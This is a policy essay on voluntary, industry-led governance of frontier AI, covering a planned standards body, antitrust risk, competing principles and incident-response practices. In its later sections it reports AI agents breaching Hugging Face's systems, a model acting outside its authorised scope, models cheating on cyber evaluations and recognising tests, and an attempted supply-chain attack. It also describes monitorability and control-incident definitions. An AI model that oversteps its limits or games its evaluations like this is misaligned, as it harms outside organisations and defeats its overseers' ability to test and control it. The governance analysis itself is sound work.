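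The companies originally wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry. Officials drafted an executive order to create it, but the draft stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. 李 puts more weight on public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The two explanations are compatible, since officials may well have listened to Zuckerberg and Huang. The White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government became more involved.

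As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, published a charter or named any members. The plan could still change, partly because the signatories of the White House Accord, including Zuckerberg and Huang, have separately promised to meet regularly about standards.

### What FINRA has that the new body would lack

FINRA is a private body funded by the firms it regulates. Those are the features AI companies could copy most easily, but FINRA's authority comes mainly from federal law.

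| | FINRA | The planned AI body, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join | Undecided |
| Access to evidence | Can demand records and testimony from members | Undecided whether it would even run its own tests |
| Sanctions | Can fine, suspend or expel firms and bar individuals from the business | Not set out |
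| Public agency above it | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees its rules and reviews its penalties | None planned |

A brokerage fined by FINRA can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court, but it can't resign from FINRA and keep serving the public. If membership of the AI body is voluntary, a developer told to delay a profitable release by two months can leave, release the model and face some bad publicity.

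The SEC also supervises FINRA, and that supervision has proved necessary. In the early 1990s FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, both ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many leading shares hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices, a cost to investors, at 25 cents or more. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the association had failed to police its dealers and that they had too much influence over it, and the association had to reform.

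This history supports both sides. The industry's own regulator neglected customers even though a public agency was supervising it. But the agency could force the regulator to change, and outsiders could spot the problem because share prices were public. The planned AI body would have no public agency supervising it, and outsiders have much less data on how AI developers behave.

If a government later made membership of the new body compulsory and gave it FINRA's power to impose serious penalties, it would probably also have to put the body under a public supervisor. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional to let a private body end a company's business without government review.

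The body could gain some power without a statute. Insurers and large customers could require its certificates. In California, a developer's framework must explain how the company approaches "industry-consensus best practices", and a standard agreed by several of the largest developers would be an obvious candidate. But this power would depend on outsiders choosing to use the standard, as with any other voluntary guide.

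### Capture by the largest firms

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails. "The dispute is over who writes them," he wrote, according to The Straits Times. Cohere later signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which has a broader group behind it, and this supports his account of the dispute. Gomez has a commercial interest in stopping his rivals from writing the rules, but he could still be right that they have a commercial interest in writing them.

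Stan lists Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg among the recent critics of self-regulation. According to 李, someone who worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new institution, whether or not it solves the problem. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Forum and have not publicly explained why a second industry body would succeed where the first has not.

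The best argument for involving developers is that they know things nobody else does. They see how a model behaves during training, which safeguards their own staff have broken, and what nearly went wrong inside the company. A guide written without them might require tests that don't work, or leave out a danger that every developer already knows about.

This is a strong argument for involving developers, but a weaker one for letting them decide. The Forum's report on testing draws on METR, Britain's AI Security Institute and NIST, so the developers evidently think that outsiders have useful knowledge. The people under discussion for scientific adviser to the new body include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In any case, a committee can use technical knowledge to judge how likely a model is to help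 a terrorist, but not to decide how much of that risk the public should bear.

The companies could answer much of the objection by giving people from outside the industry a majority on the board, letting developers advise on methods, and publishing the board's reasons when it rejects outside advice. FINRA's board already has more public members than industry members.

### Barriers to smaller rivals

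Some people in the industry fear that the new body will raise the cost of entering the market and leave competitors, especially developers of open models, with little say in the standards. The cost could matter a great deal. If the required tests cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend 10%. (These are invented figures.)

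The organisers can answer that they mean to cover only the most capable models. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but the new body could include their models if they crossed a capability threshold that it would set. The body could also charge fees in proportion to revenue, as FINRA partly does.

The smaller companies have no vote under either answer. A developer that is exempt today could cross the threshold in a year and find that its largest competitors had already written the rules. The founders would lose little by letting such companies help draft the standards before the standards apply to them.

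### Antitrust

Gomez's word "cartel" also points to a legal risk. American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety standard can do that by excluding a rival's product.

A formal standards body is not automatically safe from capture by an industry. In 1980, the National Fire Protection Association voted on a proposal, already approved by one of its committees, to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its widely used electrical code. The association had formal procedures, but its membership was open, so makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued one of the steel companies, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the company had no immunity from antitrust law.

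The AI companies have a fairly good reply if they confine themselves to testing and reporting. Courts usually weigh a safety standard's benefits against its harm to competition rather than condemning it automatically. A 2004 law also protects standards organisations that follow open and balanced procedures, including by lowering the damages they owe if they lose a case. However, it does not protect the companies taking part, and a body controlled by three competitors might not qualify as balanced.

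Coordinating a slowdown would be much riskier legally. Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in September, and Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. If competitors agreed to release models less often, a court could easily treat that as an agreement to restrict supply. They could not rely on safety as a general excuse. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

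Government supervision would help here too. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising them. The AI companies lost the prospect of a similar defence when the executive order stalled. Good intentions and a well-designed board can do less to answer this objection than the other two.

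### The competing texts

In *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant counted 634 AI soft-law programmes that appeared between 2001 and 2019. Only about 30% of these publicly mentioned any way to enforce or implement them. Three more soft-law texts appeared in the last two months of 2026, and their authors claim authority in quite different ways.

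Both governments and companies support the Paris call of 9 November. President Macron assembled about 50 participants, including Altman, Amodei and the researcher Yoshua Bengio. BetaKit names Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as the six countries behind the call. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan, which attended the meeting, so the two outlets may be counting differently.

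ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes a signed agreement under which governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for evaluating the risks of advanced models, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers will disclose known risks, admit qualified independent experts and build ways to shut their systems down. Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

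The repository could be very useful to an assessor, who could compare one developer's results with another's. But in the call, the signatories only promise to write a common framework, so somebody still has to choose the tests. The French group CeSIA objects that the call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the statement but that it would "never work" without regulators to follow it up.

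The Dumfries House Principles rest on the prestige of King Charles III, who invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran "further confidential discussions" (Ditchley Foundation, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026) and published ten principles on 4 December. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) describes them as voluntary and reports that people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped to draft them. Their attendance at the launch suggests support, but no company appears to have formally signed.

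The principles are much more general than a best-practice guide. They call for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design, and for human responsibility where the stakes are highest. One principle, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". An auditor could not apply that without knowing what share is proportionate. The foundation hopes to offer values and limits "against which we might judge our choices" rather than prescribe a regulatory system. In IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the text but said engineers would have to turn it into responsible practice, including by deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

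Confidential talks may have helped competitors speak frankly, but they also mean that outsiders cannot see who asked for which wording. The Partnership's public comment period reduced this problem.

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, the November guidance by Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, comes from the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists. It has both Chinese and Western authors, which matters because the Chinese government did not join the Paris call and the three companies behind the planned standards authority are all American. The guidance covers only model specifications, and agreement on those does not show that Chinese and American developers would accept common limits on dangerous capabilities or let each other's auditors in. But the narrow scope is also an advantage, because a safety team can adopt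 the guidance without giving up any of the broader guides.

### Does overlap help or hinder a common reference?

Safety teams have limited time to read so many guides, and a company that can choose between ten may pick the easiest and still truthfully say that it follows recognised practice. Each organisation that writes a guide also has a reason to promote its own, since recommending a competitor's rarely helps it raise money.

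Overlap can also make agreement more visible. The Partnership's guidance, the Paris call and the White House Accord all ask for some form of independent assessment. A developer that refuses it can no longer dismiss the idea as one charity's opinion, and someone suing the developer could cite all three as evidence that the precaution was well known. A practice becomes harder to call unreasonable as more authors with different interests recommend it.

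This helps establish which subjects a careful developer should address, but not how to address them. The three texts differ on who should do the assessing and what the assessors should examine. Further documents that only recommend independent testing would not give an auditor any more detail.

Earlier cases suggest that when there are many guides, one becomes the common reference if an authoritative body backs it. ETSI did this for the British code for connected devices, and governments did it for the OECD's AI Principles. Overlap among guides therefore makes agreement on a list of topics more likely, but agreement on a single text somewhat less likely unless a government or standards body picks one.

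Britain will soon have an opportunity to give a guide international backing. It takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in January 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at their Manchester summit that November, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. If the agreement named an existing guide or standard, that would do more for the text's authority than another ten corporate endorsements, though the negotiators may find it easier to write a new one.

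## Where do voluntary frameworks fall short, and what speaks for keeping them voluntary?

Even if governments agreed on a single voluntary guide, it would work only if companies followed it when doing so cost them money. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and American rules for medical devices. He rates developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest design of the six, but also the one that operates for the most capable systems. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are his own judgement. Similarly, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks.

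### Competition

Suppose two developers, Elm and Fir, each decide whether to follow a guide or skip it. Following it means more testing and a later release. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the two companies, with Elm's result first.

| | Fir follows | Fir skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Elm follows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Elm skips** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Fir follows the guide, Elm gets 3 by following it too and 4 by skipping it. If Fir skips it, Elm gets 1 by following it and 2 by skipping it. Whatever Fir does, Elm gains 1 by skipping the guide, and Fir is in the same position. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip the guide and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had followed it.

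Elm is better off not skipping once the expected penalty, which is the penalty's size multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds 1. A penalty of 4 therefore deters Elm only if the chance of being caught is more than a quarter. If outsiders catch skipping one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10.

Real penalties vary greatly by this measure. Suppose skipping a round of tests would earn a developer an extra $50 million. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so a single violation would be profitable even if the state were certain to find out. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which would deter it if the chance of getting caught were above about one in twelve.

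Companies might also cooperate without any regulator, because they face the same choice with every new model. Suppose Elm and Fir each follow the guide for as long as the other does. If Elm skips once, it gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, because both companies then get 2 instead of 3. If Elm values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, its future losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than 1 when *d* is above one half. This arrangement only works if Fir can tell that Elm skipped, and outsiders have found it very hard to tell what AI companies do. It also fails if Elm believes the next model will decide who wins the race, since Elm then has little reason to care about later rounds.

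Anthropic's behaviour in early 2026 fits this logic fairly well. In its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

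A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, leaving the public no safer. But a pause that depends on having a lead applies only when pausing is easiest. In a close race nobody has a significant lead, so if Elm and Fir both adopted this condition, neither would have to stop when each had the strongest reason to cut corners.

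Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some of their work later that year:

- In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI later said that it restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause.
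- Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted cyber evaluations run by outside parties and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

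Based on the numbers in the table, neither company had an incentive to do any of this. The most likely explanation is that the table leaves out the harm a company can do to itself. If skipping a safeguard adds a 5% chance of an accident that would mean a loss of 30 for Elm, the expected loss is 1.5, which is enough to justify following the guide even if nobody is watching. By August, models from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems, so an accident no longer looked hypothetical. The August pauses were also short and close together, which limited how far either company could fall behind the other.

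OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because the company gave up a planned release over a problem it had found in its own tests. But it did so soon after a very public accident. No case from 2026 shows a company taking a long, costly pause over a danger that only its own staff could see while a competitor kept going.

These pauses are also weak evidence for the guides. Lehane attributes OpenAI's willingness to stop to the company's own framework, and proposes shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Such standards would address the problem in the table, provided someone could check whether competitors followed them. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes five tests for any new government policy, one of which is that it should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious laboratories.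 A guide that only careful companies follow fails that test unless customers, insurers or governments reward them for following it.

### Harm during training and testing

The Partnership on AI's guidance adds most of its safeguards as more people gain access to a model, but in July 2026, OpenAI agents caused harm before any customer could use them. During an internal test of their hacking abilities, the agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting service. They gained access to its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

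A developer that had followed the Partnership's checklist for closed models would have red-teamed the system and increased its capabilities in steps, but the checklist contained no advice on monitoring a model in use or reporting an incident. The Frontier Model Forum had warned that such a breach could happen. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), published seven months before the breach, also listed harmful actions by autonomous systems among the dangers that can arise before release. Yet the guides recommended few measures against this danger.

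OpenAI's own rules had a similar gap. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI could not release a model with "High" capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. The framework called for safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, only if a model reached the higher "Critical" level. It therefore did not require those safeguards while staff trained and tested a "High" model, even one too dangerous to release to customers.

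OpenAI has since changed how it handles models at this stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training now runs on isolated machines without live internet access. The company also has its strongest models try to break out, to find weaknesses in the isolation before another model does. It monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. This is OpenAI's own account, and it does not show how well the safeguards work.

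On 12 October 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute wrote that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, especially because risks now emerge during development itself. It offered to work with developers and others on new practices, which could later inform formal technical standards. The work follows the prime minister's September commitment to seek principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely.

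Testing is probably one of the practices that need work. In July the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of their cyber capabilities. It later disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine tests. The model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, an attempt to compromise software that other people rely on. If the institute's own specialists could not fully contain an agent, simply advising developers in a guide to test thoroughly may create a new source of risk.

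It is less certain that the institute can turn its advice into firm criteria. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, so the cooperation has been useful. But a company that disliked a proposed practice could threaten to withdraw its next model from testing, or the institute might soften its advice to avoid that.

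On 16 October, three American agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, released ten voluntary practices on incidents during AI training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they also defined a new kind of event, the "SI control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies now use for AI.

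An action counts as a control incident only if it is "uninstructed". If an operator tells an agent to attack a practice copy of a website and the agent breaks into the real one, that is a control incident. If the agent broke into the real site because a criminal had hidden instructions in a web page, it would not be, because somebody had directed the action. It could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The agencies also define a near miss, so that companies can learn from an agent that almost escaped.

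Several of the practices are specific enough to check. A developer should keep tamper-resistant logs, shut down affected agents automatically and pause similar ones. Before restarting, it should verify that its improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. An auditor could ask to see the replay. The agencies also warn developers not to resume training in a way that reinforces the behaviour or makes it harder to detect.

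Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect these practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. They could be right, since NIST's older cybersecurity framework gained similar standing, and insurers will need a definition of an incident. But the lead writer contributes to NIST's AI consortium, and no court or insurer appears to have used the practices this way yet.

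The American practices are the best evidence against the complaint that voluntary guides come too late. They appeared three months after the Hugging Face breach, which is very fast for a government document. But ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the agencies built on a workshop that NIST held in May, and that a White House plan had called for such work in July 2025. The guidance came fifteen months after that plan, and the breach happened in the meantime.

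### Companies and models outside the guides

A voluntary guide can do little about a developer that ignores it, and even companies that have made a promise do not always keep it. METR reported in December 2025 that twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments and that twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy, so at least eight of the twenty had not published the policy they had promised. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no policy either.

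This matters more because the companies outside the guides are catching up in at least one area, according to the AI Security Institute. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models whose weights anyone can download, on cyber tasks, and they performed about as well as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

Suppose a careful developer finds in January that its new model can carry out a serious cyberattack. It follows a guide exactly, restricting access and monitoring every customer. If downloadable models continue to lag restricted ones by the same amount, anyone may be able to download a comparable model between May and August. Users could then remove that model's safeguards, and its developer could not recall the copies.

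Developers of open models can try to build in protection that is harder to remove, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The AI Security Institute tested this method on open models that work with proteins and found it effective, but not necessarily durable if someone trained the model further. A guide can recommend such filtering, but developers who follow it can't be sure that the protection will last.

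Lehane warns against turning frontier safety policy into a policy on open models. He argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier, and that they can help defenders. That is fair for most of them. But if today's closed models are already dangerous in some respect, an open model six months behind soon will be too. OpenAI sells access to closed models, although Lehane writes that America needs both open and closed ones.

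Making a guide compulsory would solve only part of this problem. A national law can punish companies that do business in the country and regulate the services that host models there, but it has much less effect on a foreign developer that publishes a model online for free. The Partnership's guidance already gives hosting services and companies that adapt models their own responsibilities, but reluctant ones still lack a reason to accept them.

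Following a guide can also be worthwhile even if it only delays the spread of a dangerous capability, because a few months may let defenders use the frontier model to repair their systems first. ITPro reports that two British pilot schemes have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. The same delay would help less against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than patching software.

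### The case for voluntary guidance

Supporters of voluntary guidance can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that binding rules would be worse for now. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

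Safety testing methods are still immature, which is a reason to keep frameworks voluntary. Bengio and colleagues report that since 2024 it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a 2024 law had required every frontier model to pass a particular safety test before release, developers would still have to run that test, although a pass would mean less each year, and companies could cite the pass as proof that they had done enough. The publisher of a voluntary guide could withdraw the test as soon as researchers showed that models recognised it.

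*Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, calls the measurement of AI safety "still relatively immature". Companies have an interest in saying so, because it postpones any obligation to pass safety evaluations. But independent testers have reported similar difficulties, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on trusting the companies.

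The best reply is that a law need not contain the test itself. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that Congress create a regulator to set minimum standards, drawing on industry practice, government analysis and independent research. The arrangement would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This is much more flexible than writing a test into a statute. However, standards could never fall below a level already set. That would stop companies from lobbying to weaken a good rule, but it might also make it harder to drop a demanding test that turned out to measure the wrong thing. This would depend largely on whether the regulator could replace one test with another.

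The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) argues that formal standards for managing AI risk are less suitable for frontier models because they predate general-purpose AI and are updated less regularly than companies' own frameworks. The initiative also finds standards useful, because decades of use in fields such as aviation and medical devices have given risk managers well-developed terms and practices.

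Keeping a guide voluntary makes fast revision possible but does not ensure it. NIST's AI 800-1, for instance, still has no final version on record. Easy revision also helps a company that wants to weaken its promises. Google DeepMind could remove the number and dates from one of its thresholds without asking anyone. Speed is a clear advantage only if someone other than the company that must follow the guide publishes it and marks every change.

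Developers learn things during training that a regulator would struggle to discover. One example is what OpenAI calls monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I will cheat on this test" in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. A developer can track monitorability throughout training and find out what weakens it. A regulator that saw only the finished model might not know that this property needed protecting.

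Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts this argument up to a point. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* acknowledges that frontier laboratories have deep technical expertise, but its first condition for any federal law is that developers should not set the safety standards alone. Their expertise is a good reason to involve them early but only a weak reason to leave the final decision to them, since a regulator can obtain their knowledge by consulting them, as NIST did, or by requiring them to report what they find.

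A voluntary practice also gives lawmakers something to copy, and companies that already follow it have less to change when a law arrives. Britain's code for connected devices showed which rules manufacturers could follow before three of them became law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May 2026, explains how the company's existing safety practices match the requirements of California's SB 53 and the EU's code. OpenAI will still keep its older voluntary framework, partly for practices that go beyond the law, and the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

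Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, writes that the joint commitment between leading developers and the White House "charts a path toward a self-regulation standard" for frontier AI. He calls it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered. People who see self-regulation as a lasting arrangement will judge a guide by how well it works without a law. Lehane, by contrast, wants companies to start on voluntary standards now but says these should complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them. People can therefore support the same guide but expect opposite results from it.

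Governments also have choices between a purely voluntary guide and a general legal duty. RAND, an American research organisation, has set out several for AI security:

- The government sets and enforces standards for high-risk developers.
- The government authorises particular developers to supply federal agencies.
- An industry consortium certifies companies that comply.
- Companies regulate themselves, but the government helps to develop standards and shares intelligence and expertise.

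Authorising suppliers is an attractive compromise. No law would require developers to follow the standard, but a developer that ignored it would lose federal business. In the game between Elm and Fir, skipping the guide would then have a cost. How well this worked would depend on how much each company wanted the contracts.

### Does voluntary guidance delay law?

A voluntary scheme can give politicians a reason to put off legislation. When the White House's plan for a joint regulator stalled in 2026, officials told the companies to reach agreement among themselves first. Since then, the administration has been able to cite the White House Accord, a voluntary arrangement. This doesn't prove that voluntary schemes caused the delay, because the plan had run into opposition before the companies signed anything.

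Voluntary guidance seems more likely to lead to law when a government plans to check the results and is prepared to act on them. British ministers began consulting on regulation seven months after publishing the code for connected devices. Britain's current position on AI is much less definite. According to ITPro, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that the government had offered no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Even incident reporting was only under consideration, and the duty might fall on the victims of an attack instead of the AI company. Australia's planned law results more from a breach than from the country's voluntary standard.

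Experience with voluntary rules may also lead companies to ask for compulsory ones. Lehane supports national safety requirements and says the recent jump in capabilities has led OpenAI to back some Californian bills that it had previously declined to endorse. A company can have a commercial reason to want regulation simply because it does not trust its competitors. If Elm already intends to follow the guide, its worst outcome is to follow alone and get 1. A well-enforced law would make Fir follow too, and both would get 3. But a company can also ask for a law that it expects to be mild, so its support for a specific bill means more than its support for regulation in general.

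In the United States, the main obstacle to a strong AI law is now the president's veto. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate following the November elections. Wiblin, who favours binding rules, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

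Wiblin thinks narrower measures, including whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting to Congress, might attract majorities that large. Voluntary guidance could save legislators a good deal of work on incident reporting. They would have to define which events a company must report, and NIST and its partners have already published a definition that developers, insurers and lawyers can test before it becomes law.
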